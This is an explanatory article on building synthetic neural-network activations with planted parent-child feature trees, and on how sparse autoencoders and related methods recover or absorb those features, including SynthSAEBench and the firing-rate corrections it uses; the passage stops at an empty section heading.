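# Synthetic activations with planted feature hierarchies for comparing dictionary learning methods

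## What is a planted feature hierarchy, and why build one?

A planted feature hierarchy is a tree of artificial concepts that researchers build into synthetic neural network data to test dictionary learning methods. These methods try to break up the numbers inside a neural network into meaningful parts, such as "this word is a name" or "this word begins with S". They are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer how trained networks compute. Nobody has the correct list of parts for a real network, so researchers can't mark a method's answer right or wrong. With synthetic data, they can check the answer against the concepts they planted.

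### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). That list is an activation vector. Its individual entries seldom mean anything clear in a language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, work instead with features, which are directions in the space of activation vectors, each standing for one concept. On this view an activation vector $a$ is a weighted sum:

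$$a = x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_N d_N$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and $x_i$ is the feature's strength. A feature fires on an input when its strength is above zero. One piece of evidence for this picture is an old result on word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Researchers call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis, and it is still unproven.

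Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A network with 768 numbers per token has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles, and it can use these for features. The features then interfere, because when one fires, every feature whose direction overlaps with its own appears to fire faintly. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that only a few fire at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features fired all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

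Superposition makes features hard to identify. They do not line up with individual entries of the activation vector, and a method that finds at most one direction per dimension will miss most of them.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for pulling features apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on another network's activation vectors. Its encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a longer list $f$ with one entry for each latent, a latent being one learned unit of the SAE:

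$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that many latents can be silent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the latents that are active:

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

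Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction belonging to one latent, and the columns together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to keep two quantities small, the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty:

$$\text{error} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

$\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes activity relative to error. In this classic version, the L1 SAE, the decoder directions are usually fixed at length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long. Other versions enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each input, BatchTopK makes the same kind of selection across a whole batch, and JumpReLU sets any latent below a learned threshold to zero.

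Dictionary learning methods are trained to reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely, and neither objective refers to features. The hope is that the sparsest way to rebuild an activation vector is to use the directions that actually went into it. Whether this is true depends on how the features behave, most of all on which ones fire together.

### Why a language model cannot supply the answer key

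Directly checking the latents of an SAE trained on a language model would require knowing the model's true features and the inputs on which each one fires, which nobody knows. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) say the success of SAEs is hard to measure for this reason. They instead pick a specific task, list the concepts that matter for it, compute a dictionary with those concepts as labels, and compare the SAE with that dictionary. This works only for concepts that somebody thought to list.

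Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, such as reconstruction accuracy or how easily a person or another model can describe what a latent responds to. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) gives a reason to distrust these measures. It reports broadly similar scores, across model sizes and layers, for SAEs trained on ordinary language models and SAEs trained on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input text, so its latents may still be meaningful. But a good score is not enough to show that an SAE has found what a model learned.

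The right answer is known for a few concepts even in a language model, and one of them shows what the indirect measures can miss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the first letters of words, which can always be checked by spelling. It reports a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S" in an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. The latent detected S-words fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81 out of 1, but it did not fire on the word "short". Anyone browsing the inputs on which it fires would have seen a list of S-words, with nothing to show that "short" was missing. For a concept such as deception, which has no spelling rule, a gap like this could go unnoticed indefinitely.

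Synthetic activations provide ground truth for every feature. The experimenter chooses the directions $d_i$, randomly samples which features fire on each input, adds them up, and gives the SAE only the sums. After training, one can measure how closely each latent's direction matches a true one, on which inputs a latent fires when its feature does not (and the reverse), and whether the SAE uses as many latents per input as there are features present. One can also change a single property of the data while keeping the rest fixed and see how the dictionary changes, which no one can do with the features of a language model.

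Failure on such a test is stronger evidence about a method than success. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes its large synthetic benchmark as a "controlled lower-bound test". The data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model, where the hypothesis may hold only in part. A method that succeeds could still fail on a real model, since real activations may contain difficulties that the generator lacks. The argument from failure also assumes that the synthetic data are easier than real data in every respect that matters. If the generator's features fire too often or overlap too much, a method could fail on the benchmark even though it would have worked on a language model.

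### Parents, children and absorption

Many concepts imply others. For example, "Lily" is a female name, and every female name is a name. Chanin and colleagues say that two features form a hierarchy, as parent and child, if the parent fires every time the child fires. The parent can also fire without the child, as a "female name" feature would on "Emma". A planted hierarchy is one or more separate trees of these parent-child pairs, and the generator enforces the rule by switching off any child whose parent is inactive.

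Feature absorption is an error in which the latent for a parent feature does not activate on inputs where a child feature is active. The child's latent includes the parent's direction as well as its own, so the reconstruction is still accurate.

The word "short" implies "starts with S", and the silent latent in Gemma Scope is a case of absorption. Chanin and colleagues found that another latent, which responds to the word "short" in its various spellings, has a direction with a small component along "starts with S". When they removed that component, the latent no longer affected the model's answer about the first letter. Similarly, if an SAE has one latent for "Lily" and one for "female name", only the first may fire on "Lily", and a researcher who relies on the second to list female names would then miss it. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024), a companion post on LessWrong,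 argues that the conditions for absorption are everywhere, since any true statement of the form "X is Y" (dogs are animals, three is a number) describes two features that fire together.

### From independent features to trees

Planting a known answer in artificial data is older than language models. In signal processing, dictionary learning is the problem of finding a set of directions such that each of many observed signals is a combination of only a few. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, asked when minimising the sum of absolute coefficients (the quantity in the L1 penalty) will find the true dictionary. They assumed a Bernoulli-Gaussian model, in which each coefficient is non-zero with a fixed probability and non-zero values come from a normal distribution. For a dictionary of $K$ directions in $K$ dimensions that overlap little, they proved that the true dictionary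 is, with high probability, a local minimum of the method's cost once the number of signals exceeds a constant times $K \log K$. This means that a search starting near the true dictionary will settle there, but one starting far away might settle elsewhere. In small two-dimensional experiments, they found hardly any wrong local minima when the signals were sparse enough. They also noted that no method can recover the order or signs of the directions, because reordering the directions or flipping their signs, and changing the coefficients to match, leaves every signal the same.

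The proof doesn't cover superposition, and it assumes that whether one coefficient is non-zero is independent of the others. *Local identifiability of $l_1$-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) gives the resulting probability that a particular set of $m$ of the $K$ coefficients is non-zero and the rest are zero as $q^m(1-q)^{K-m}$, where $q$ is the probability that each coefficient is non-zero. This probability is above zero for every possible set, including sets that contain a child without its parent, so the classical data have no hierarchy.

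Elhage and colleagues introduced synthetic features to interpretability in 2022 because they had no ground truth to check against. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random strength between 0 and 1. They used the data to learn when a network resorts to superposition, but left open how to recover the features from it. Later that year, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tried to do so in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They chose 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and made some features more common than others and some pairs more likely to occur together. They then trained an L1 SAE on this data. To their slight surprise, it recovered the true directions across an almost tenfold range of penalty strengths, and did nearly as well with a dictionary several times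 larger than necessary. They also found that an SAE with too weak a penalty could reconstruct the data well and still get the features wrong, which they could detect only because they knew the true features.

The same report gives an early warning that findings from synthetic data might not transfer to real models. Conjecture's researchers identified three signs that might indicate a successful SAE when the true features are unknown, including agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They then looked for those signs in a small six-layer language model. The plots differed so much from the synthetic ones that they could not say whether they had found the model's features. One explanation they offered was that the synthetic data did not capture important statistical properties of the real data.

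Hierarchy is such a property, and in 2024 researchers began to plant it. Chanin and colleagues suspected that absorption came from parents and children firing together, but they could not vary this in a language model. So they built four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents on them. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. Then they made one of the rare features fire only when the common one did, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and still represented the other two features perfectly. Nothing else differed between the runs, so the hierarchy caused the absorption. Others soon extended the single pair to trees with several levels, and by 2026 SynthSAEBench had more than 10,000 features planted in 128 trees.

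### The two-feature example

Most of what matters in these experiments already happens with a single parent and a single child. Take two directions at right angles, $p$ for the parent and $c$ for the child, each of length one. The parent fires on a quarter of all inputs. When the parent fires, the child fires with probability 0.2, and otherwise it never does. Both fire with strength 1. Only three activation vectors can then occur:

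| What fires | Share of inputs | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.75 | $0$ |
| parent alone | 0.20 | $p$ |
| parent and child | 0.05 | $p + c$ |

These are the rates of the common feature and its child in the experiment by Chanin and colleagues, which also included two features outside this pair. For example, $p$ could be "female name" and $c$ could be "Lily", although no real name is nearly so common. The child never fires without its parent here, whereas if the two fired independently at the same overall rates, three out of four of the child's firings would occur without the parent.

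An SAE with two latents can reconstruct this data perfectly in more than one way. It can learn the planted directions $p$ and $c$, with the parent's latent active on 25% of inputs and the child's on 5%. Or it can learn $p$ and the diagonal $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, and use only the diagonal whenever the child is active. The parent's latent is then active on only 20% of inputs, and the parent has been absorbed. Reconstruction error is zero for both dictionaries, so it can't be used to distinguish them, and the sparsity penalty is lower for the wrong one.

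Researchers have tested four kinds of method on planted trees. Flat SAEs, which include the L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU versions, treat all latents alike under a single objective. Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct the input from their first few latents alone, and also from several longer prefixes, which encourages them to put general concepts first. Tree-constrained dictionaries assign latents to parents and let a latent be active only if its parent is. Matching pursuit SAEs have no separate encoder and choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation vector.

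## How are activations with a feature tree generated?

A generator is a short program that produces synthetic activation vectors, one for each imaginary input. Before running it, the experimenter chooses a direction for every feature, a tree that links each child to its parent, and a probability of firing for each feature. For every input, the program draws which features fire, turns off any that the tree rules out, and adds up the directions of the remaining features, each scaled by its own strength.

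### One activation vector, step by step

The experimenter usually makes a feature's direction by drawing one random number per dimension from a normal distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its length. The cosine similarity of two such directions (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is typically around $1/\sqrt{D}$ in $D$ dimensions, which is 0.036 for $D = 768$. If there are no more features than dimensions, the experimenter can make the directions exactly perpendicular. Otherwise some overlap remains. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduce it with 100 small optimisation steps that push the directions apart, although they find that random directions in a large space are already close to the best possible arrangement.

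The program next draws which features fire. In the simplest generators this is one biased coin flip per feature, and the flips are independent. A child's coin can therefore come up "on" when its parent's does not. To enforce the hierarchy, the program multiplies each child's on/off value by its parent's:

$$z_{\text{child}} \leftarrow z_{\text{child}} \cdot z_{\text{parent}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a feature that fires and 0 for one that does not. This step is called parent gating. In a tree with several levels, silencing one feature also silences every feature below it.

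In the two-feature example, the parent's coin comes up "on" with probability 0.25 and the child's with probability 0.2, which gives four outcomes:

| Parent's coin | Child's coin | Probability | What fires after gating | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.60 | nothing | $0$ |
| off | on | 0.15 | nothing | $0$ |
| on | off | 0.20 | parent alone | $p$ |
| on | on | 0.05 | parent and child | $p + c$ |

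Gating changes only the second row, where the activation vector would otherwise have been $c$.

Finally, each feature that is still on gets a strength $x_i$. This is always 1 in the two-feature example, but other generators draw it at random. The activation is the sum of these features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Some generators also add the same vector $b$ to every activation.

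If a parent fires on 25% of inputs and its child's coin comes up "on" 20% of the time, the child fires on only 5% of inputs. Setting the coin's probability to 5% would make the child fire on 1.25% of inputs. Some generators avoid this by specifying the probability of each child given its parent. SynthSAEBench instead specifies the overall rate of every feature, and has to calculate the coin probabilities from those rates.

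### Generators with a handful of features

The four-feature generator of Chanin and colleagues adds two unrelated features to the two-feature example. Each added feature fires on 5% of inputs, and all four feature directions are perpendicular. On average, 0.4 features are active per input, and about two-thirds of inputs are the zero vector. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives two main reasons for these settings, though it describes most of the choices as arbitrary. The task is very easy for an SAE, and perpendicular directions prevent interference from superposition, so any error must come from the sparsity penalty.

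Chanin and colleagues then changed the settings one at a time. In one variant, the parent's strength varies around 1. The paper gives the spread as a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 0.32), but the post gives it as a standard deviation of 0.1, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the code. Another variant loosens the hierarchy so that the child fires alongside the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%.

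The four-feature data contain 0.4 active features per input on average, so even one latent per input is too many for a TopK or BatchTopK SAE. For these SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used data with 12 perpendicular features. The parent fires with probability 0.4, the child with probability 0.6 when the parent fires, and the other ten with probability 0.15 each. On average, 2.14 features are active per input, close to the two latents that their BatchTopK SAE was allowed.

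*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* also has a version with superposition, which puts ten features into nine dimensions. An optimiser spreads the feature directions as far apart as it can, so every pair has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude. The parent again fires on 25% of inputs, and the other nine features, including its one child, fire on 5% each. The post describes this as more intense superposition than one would expect in a real language model.

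Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, planted a larger tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, in which several features have children. Sampling starts from a root that is always on and does not count as a feature. Moving outwards from the root, each feature fires with a set probability if its parent has fired. A feature's overall rate is the product of the probabilities along its path from the root, so no correction is needed. For example, a child that fires with probability 0.2 under a feature that fires with probability 0.25 has an overall rate of 0.05, as in the two-feature example. Some siblings (children of the same parent) are mutually exclusive, so at most one of them can fire on any input. Each active feature adds its direction with strength 1. An earlier version of this toy model used 30 dimensions and drew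 the strengths from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05.

An average of 1.2338 features in the 20-feature tree are active per input. During training, Bussmann and colleagues adjusted the sparsity penalty until their Matryoshka SAE had the same average number of active latents. Nobody could do this with a language model, so the test gives the method some help it would not have in practice.

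| Generator | Features | Dimensions | Strength when firing | True L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues, main version | 4 | 50 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Chanin and colleagues, BatchTopK version | 12 | enough for all to be perpendicular | 1 | 2.14 |
| *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, with superposition | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Bussmann and colleagues | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench-16k | 16,384 | 768 | about 4 to 5 on average | about 34 |

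### The SynthSAEBench generator

Small generators are good for isolating one cause at a time, but a method that handles 20 features may still fail on thousands. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object that every research group built its own toy data, so results from different papers could not be compared. Their benchmark provides one large, fixed configuration, SynthSAEBench-16k, and the code to build it. The steps are the same as in the two-feature example, but most are more elaborate.

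| Setting | Value in SynthSAEBench-16k |
|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 features in 768 dimensions |
| Trees | 128 roots, four children per parent, three levels below the root |
| Siblings | all mutually exclusive |
| Target firing rates | from 0.4 down to 0.0005 |
| Average strength | 5.0 for the most frequent feature, falling steadily to 4.0 for the rarest |
| Standard deviation of strength | differs by feature, typically around 0.5 |
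| Fixed vector $b$ | length 0.5 |

Each tree has one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, for a total of 85 features. The 128 trees contain 10,880 features, and the remaining 5,504 features have neither parents nor children.

The target firing rates follow a Zipfian distribution, in which the rate falls as a power of the feature's rank. The rate of the feature with rank $i$ is proportional to $i^{-0.5}$ before rescaling to the range in the table, so a feature with rank 400 is about half as frequent as one with rank 100. The distribution is modeled on natural language, where word frequencies follow a similar law. Features fill the trees level by level, from most to least frequent, so no child has a higher target rate than its parent.

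The program decides which features fire by drawing a number $g_i$ from a standard normal distribution for each feature. The feature fires if $g_i$ is above a threshold, which is chosen to give the desired firing rate. For example, the threshold is 0.674 for a rate of 0.25 and 1.645 for a rate of 0.05. If the numbers are independent, this is equivalent to flipping a biased coin for each feature. But the program can also draw correlated numbers, which makes some features tend to fire together without changing how often each one fires.

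Correlating 16,384 numbers directly would take a table with 268 million entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead use a low-rank correlation, in which all features share 25 random numbers per input:

$$g_i = \sum_{j=1}^{25} F_{ij}\,\epsilon_j + \sqrt{\delta_i}\;\eta_i$$

The shared numbers are $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_{25}$, and $\eta_i$ is a random number for feature $i$ alone. The weight $F_{ij}$ is drawn once from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, and $\delta_i$ is set so that $g_i$ has variance 1. Two features with similar weights will tend to rise and fall together. About a quarter of the variance of each $g_i$ comes from the shared numbers, and the correlation between the $g$ values of two features is typically about 0.05, positive or negative. Even a correlation of 0.05 makes two features that each fire on 1% of inputs fire together about 1.4 times as often as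 independent features would.

After the draw, the program applies the tree in three steps. Parent gating comes first. Mutual exclusion follows: if several children of the same parent are still on, the program picks one of them at random and silences the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of "dog" and "bird", which are both animals, though no single thing is both. The last step is magnitude scaling, which multiplies the strength of each surviving child by the strength of its parent relative to the parent's average $\bar{\mu}_{\text{parent}}$:

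$$x_{\text{child}} \leftarrow x_{\text{child}} \cdot \frac{x_{\text{parent}}}{\bar{\mu}_{\text{parent}}}$$

For example, if a parent with an average strength of 5 fires at 6, a child that would have fired at 4.5 fires at 4.5 × 6/5 = 5.4. This scaling is meant to make a feature for golden retrievers strong when the feature for dogs is strong. Dividing by the parent's average keeps the child's average strength the same.

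About 34 features are active on an average input. Their directions are nearly perpendicular and their strengths are close to 5, so a typical activation vector should have a length a little under $5\sqrt{34} \approx 29$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report an average of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, which matches layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on this data, because an SAE for a language model presumably always has fewer latents than the model has true features. They put the true L0 at about 25 when counting only the 4,096 most frequent features, which is the more suitable target for an SAE of that size.

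On a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor, the program generates about 300,000 activation vectors per second, or 100 million in roughly five minutes. Training an SAE on the recommended 200 million vectors takes 15 to 20 minutes. Generation slows from about 600,000 vectors per second with fewer than 1,000 features to 7,000 per second with a million, at which speed 100 million vectors take four hours. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose 16,384 features as a compromise. These speeds are practical because the low-rank correlation needs only 25 weights per feature, and the code that applies the tree processes only the features that are on, a tiny fraction of the total.

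Anyone can change one setting and rebuild the model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested versions with between 256 and 1,536 dimensions, versions with correlation weights from zero to two and a half times the standard size, and one with deeper, narrower trees. The deeper version has two children per parent and six levels below the root, which puts 16,256 of the 16,384 features in a tree. The same software can also produce small generators. Decode Research's *Synthetic Data*, part of the documentation for the open-source SAELens library, shows how to write a tree as a nested list, using an example where a feature has two children and one of them has a child of its own. The page also shows how to plant correlations between 16 features with strengths from 0.3 to 0.8, many times larger than those in the standard benchmark.

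### Correcting the firing rates

Gating and mutual exclusion both reduce how often a child fires. Without a correction, a feature with a target rate of 0.05 would fire much less often than that, and features deep in a tree would almost never fire. SynthSAEBench compensates by raising the initial probability of drawing each child.

To correct for gating, the program draws child $i$ with probability $p_i / p_P$, where $p_i$ is the child's target rate and $p_P$ is its parent's. The calculation doesn't need the rates of higher ancestors because the parent has had its own correction. For example, if a grandparent, parent and child have target rates of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01, the program draws the parent with probability 0.25 and the child with probability 0.2. The child then fires on $0.2 \times 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.01$ of inputs, which matches its target rate.

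Mutual exclusion needs a further correction, because a child can lose its place to a sibling. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate how many siblings a child will compete with on average when the parent fires, and multiply by one plus that number:

$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{p_i}{p_P}\left(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{p_P}\right)$$

The sum runs over the child's siblings. For example, suppose a parent fires on 20% of inputs and has four mutually exclusive children, each with a target rate of 0.05. The gating correction draws each child with probability $0.05/0.2 = 0.25$. When the parent fires, the probability that at least one child is drawn is $1 - 0.75^4 = 0.684$. Exactly one child is then kept, and all four are equally likely to be kept, so each fires on $0.2 \times 0.684 / 4 = 0.034$ of inputs, about a third below its target.

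With the sibling correction, each child has $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$ competing siblings on average, so the program draws it with probability $0.25 \times 1.75 = 0.4375$. The chance that the program draws at least one child is now $1 - 0.5625^4 = 0.900$, and each child fires on $0.2 \times 0.900 / 4 = 0.045$ of inputs.

| Correction | Probability of drawing each child | Rate of each child (target 0.05) | Inputs where the parent fires alone |
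|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.163 |
| gating only | 0.25 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| gating and siblings | 0.4375 | 0.045 | 0.020 |

The remaining 10% gap arises because the formula is only a first-order approximation. A parent that fires too rarely also lowers the firing rates of its children. If a grandchild has a target rate of 0.01 and its parent fires at 0.045 instead of 0.05, the grandchild will fire at a rate of at most 0.009. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the correction also assumes that siblings are drawn independently, which the planted correlations violate. They still find that the correction brings the actual rates much closer to the targets.

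No correction can achieve some target firing rates. Mutually exclusive children cannot together fire more often than their parent, so their target rates must not add up to more than the parent's. The example is exactly at that limit, because four children at 0.05 each add up to the parent's rate of 0.2. To reach 0.05, the program would have to draw every child every time and then pick one, and the parent would never fire without a child.

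The last column of the table also matters for recovery, because the parent's direction appears by itself only on inputs where the parent fires alone. With both corrections, this happens on 2% of inputs, or one in ten of the parent's firings, compared with four in five in the two-feature example. Two generators with the same trees and parent firing rates can therefore provide very different amounts of evidence that the parent is a separate feature.

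### What the settings assume about real features

Every generator here assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds and that a child's direction adds to its parent's. Some concepts may occupy a curved or circular region of the activation space. These generators never produce such features, so they cannot be used to test how a method handles them.

The tree is also a simplification because each feature has at most one parent, while real concepts can easily have several. For example, the word "short" starts with S and is an adjective, and neither property implies the other. Strict gating is reasonable for definitions and spelling, where a child cannot occur without its parent, but less reasonable for looser associations. Among the small generators, only the variant by Chanin and colleagues in which the child sometimes fires alone relaxes it.

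Mutual exclusion suits concepts that are alternative descriptions of the same thing. It is more doubtful for an activation vector that may carry information about a whole sentence, since a sentence can mention both a dog and a bird. Exclusion also makes the parent harder to isolate. If each of four children fires with probability 0.25 given the parent, the parent is alone in 32% of its firings when the children are independent, but never when they are exclusive. Real parent features may almost never fire alone. Any token that starts with S is some particular word or piece of a word, so if a model had a feature for each of these, "starts with S" would never fire without one of them.

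The choice of strengths affects how well one latent can stand in for two features, as the diagonal latent does in the two-feature example. If strengths vary independently, the mixture changes from one input to the next and a single latent leaves some error. Magnitude scaling partly undoes this. With scaling, the vector for a parent and child becomes

$$x_p\,p + x_c\,\frac{x_p}{\bar{\mu}_p}\,c = x_p\left(p + \frac{x_c}{\bar{\mu}_p}\,c\right)$$

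where $x_c$ is the child's strength before scaling. The parent's strength now stretches the whole vector without turning it, and the proportions depend only on the child's own draw. If both strengths vary by about 10%, the ratio between them varies by about 14% without scaling and 10% with it. Scaling is therefore a plausible assumption about real features that also makes it slightly easier for a method to merge a child with its parent.

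Superposition is probably the setting that most distinguishes SynthSAEBench from the small generators. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure it by finding each feature's largest cosine similarity with any other feature and averaging these. The average is about 0.15 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and would be zero if all the features were perpendicular. If 34 features fire on one input with strength 5, their random overlaps with the direction of an inactive feature add up to a typical value of $5\sqrt{34/768} \approx 1$, so the inactive feature looks as if it were firing at about a fifth of normal strength. This does not matter much when real firings have strengths of 4 or 5, but it does when strengths vary so widely that many real firings are weak. In versions of the benchmark where the standard deviation of the strengths rises as high as 10, every method becomes worse at telling when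 features fire.

Nobody knows how much superposition a real model has. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would have an average overlap of about 0.15 in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, which has around 2,000 dimensions. The number of dimensions matters much more than the number of features. By their calculation, even ten trillion features would overlap by less than 0.1 in 6,000 dimensions. If so, the benchmark has more interference than a large modern language model would, and could be harder than the real task in this respect. That weakens the argument that methods that fail on synthetic data will also fail on real models.

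Most of the other settings have no comparable estimate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know what number of features, strength of correlation or amount of hierarchy would be realistic. The lengths of the activation vectors match those of a real model, but many combinations of features and strengths would produce the same lengths. Their main safeguard is to change one setting at a time and check whether the ranking of methods changes.

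## What counts as recovering the planted tree?

The experimenter knows which tree was planted, but a dictionary learning method is given only the activation vectors. If two dictionaries reproduce those vectors equally well, the data can't show which one was planted. With a parent and a child there are always several such dictionaries, so any recovery score depends partly on what the experimenter counts as correct.

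### Several dictionaries fit the same data

In the two-feature example, the planted dictionary and the absorbed one both reproduce every activation vector exactly:

| What fires | Share of inputs | Latents used by $\{p, c\}$ | Latents used by $\{p, p+c\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.75 | none | none |
| parent alone | 0.20 | $p$ | $p$ |
| parent and child | 0.05 | $p$ and $c$ | $p+c$ |
| Average active latents per input | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

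The latent written $p+c$ has the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ and fires with strength $\sqrt{2}$.

A different generator could produce exactly the same data using two features that have no parent-child relation and never fire together. One would have direction $p$ and fire on 20% of inputs, and the other would have direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ and fire on 5%. For that generator, the right answer is $\{p, p+c\}$ rather than $\{p, c\}$. In the original experiment, $\{p, c\}$ is correct only because the experimenter knows how the data were generated.

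These two dictionaries are the ends of a continuous range. For any $\mu$ between 0 and 1,

$$p + c = (1-\mu)\,p + (c + \mu\,p)$$

Here the child's latent has the direction $c + \mu p$ (rescaled to length one), and the parent's latent fires at strength $1-\mu$ when the child is present. At $\mu = 0$ this is the planted dictionary. At $\mu = 1$ the parent's latent does not fire on child inputs, which is full absorption. For $0 < \mu < 1$, the error is zero, the average number of active latents is 0.30, and both latents fire on exactly the right inputs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the same identity with $\mu$ below zero, where the child's latent contains a negative amount of the parent and the parent's latent fires more strongly to compensate. They conclude that directions are not strictly unique when one feature implies another, but that their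 alternatives still agree on when each feature fires.

Sparsity rules out some of the other exact fits. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". That person would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree alone. The equivalent dictionary here is $\{p+c, -c\}$, which reproduces the data exactly but needs two latents whenever the parent fires alone, for an average of 0.45 active latents per input. Choosing the dictionary with the fewest active latents therefore excludes $\{p+c, -c\}$, but it also selects the absorbed dictionary over the planted one.

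Theorems about when sparse data determine their dictionary usually exclude this situation. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016), Charles Garfinkle and Christopher Hillar rely on the singleton intersection property, which requires that, for each feature, the sets of features that fire together and include it have only that feature in common. In the two-feature example, the parent meets this requirement because it sometimes fires alone, but the child does not because the only set that includes it is $\{p, c\}$. A child in a planted hierarchy always fails, since its parent is in every set that includes it.

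### When varying strengths favour the planted answer

All of this assumes that features fire at a fixed strength. Suppose instead that the strengths $x_p$ and $x_c$ vary independently, each with mean 1 and standard deviation $s$. The activation vector on a child input is then $x_p\,p + x_c\,c$, and its direction changes from one input to the next. A single latent with direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ captures only the part of the vector along that direction. The rest has length $|x_p - x_c|/\sqrt{2}$, so the expected squared error is

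$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(x_p - x_c)^2}{2}\right] = \frac{2s^2}{2} = s^2$$

For $s = 0.05$, the value in the early version of the toy model by Bussmann and colleagues, the error is 0.0025 on child inputs, which have a squared length of about 2. Child inputs are only 5% of the data, so the absorbed dictionary would still explain 99.95% of the variance in the two-feature example. At $s = 0.3$ the error is 0.09 and the explained variance is about 98%. The planted dictionary fits the data better in both cases, but only slightly in the first.

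In the variant where Chanin and colleagues varied only the parent's strength, a merged latent has an error of about $s^2/2$, where $s$ is the spread of that strength. Their paper and the companion post give conflicting figures for $s$, which lead to errors of 0.05 and 0.005, a tenfold difference in how strongly the data count against full absorption.

Varying strengths do less to rule out partial absorption. In general,

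$$x_p\,p + x_c\,c = (x_p - \mu x_c)\,p + x_c\,(c + \mu\,p)$$

and this is still an exact fit as long as $x_p - \mu x_c$ is not negative, because SAE latents cannot fire at negative strengths. For $s = 0.05$ and $\mu = 0.8$, the parent's latent has an average strength of 0.2 on child inputs and stays above zero on more than 99.9% of them. The child's latent can therefore contain a large share of the parent at almost no cost in reconstruction.

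Excluding every positive $\mu$ requires the child to sometimes be many times stronger than the parent, which Peng and colleagues allow. They prove that if a dictionary has nearly optimal error and the right number of active latents, then for each common enough family of one parent and two children, it contains latents that fire almost exactly when the parent and each child do. In their setting, exactly one child is active whenever the parent is, so the parent never fires alone and the wide range of strengths is needed to separate it from its children. The theorem covers when the latents fire but not their directions. We can also conclude little from it about generators with strengths close to 1, where the child is never much stronger than the parent.

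Siblings that fire together limit absorption too. If two children can occur together with their parent, and their latents contain shares $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of it, then the parent's latent must fire at $1 - \mu_1 - \mu_2$ when both are present. With fixed strengths, an exact fit requires the shares to add up to no more than 1, so one child can absorb the parent completely only if the other absorbs none of it. Mutually exclusive children can each absorb the whole parent.

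### What happens when children scale with their parents

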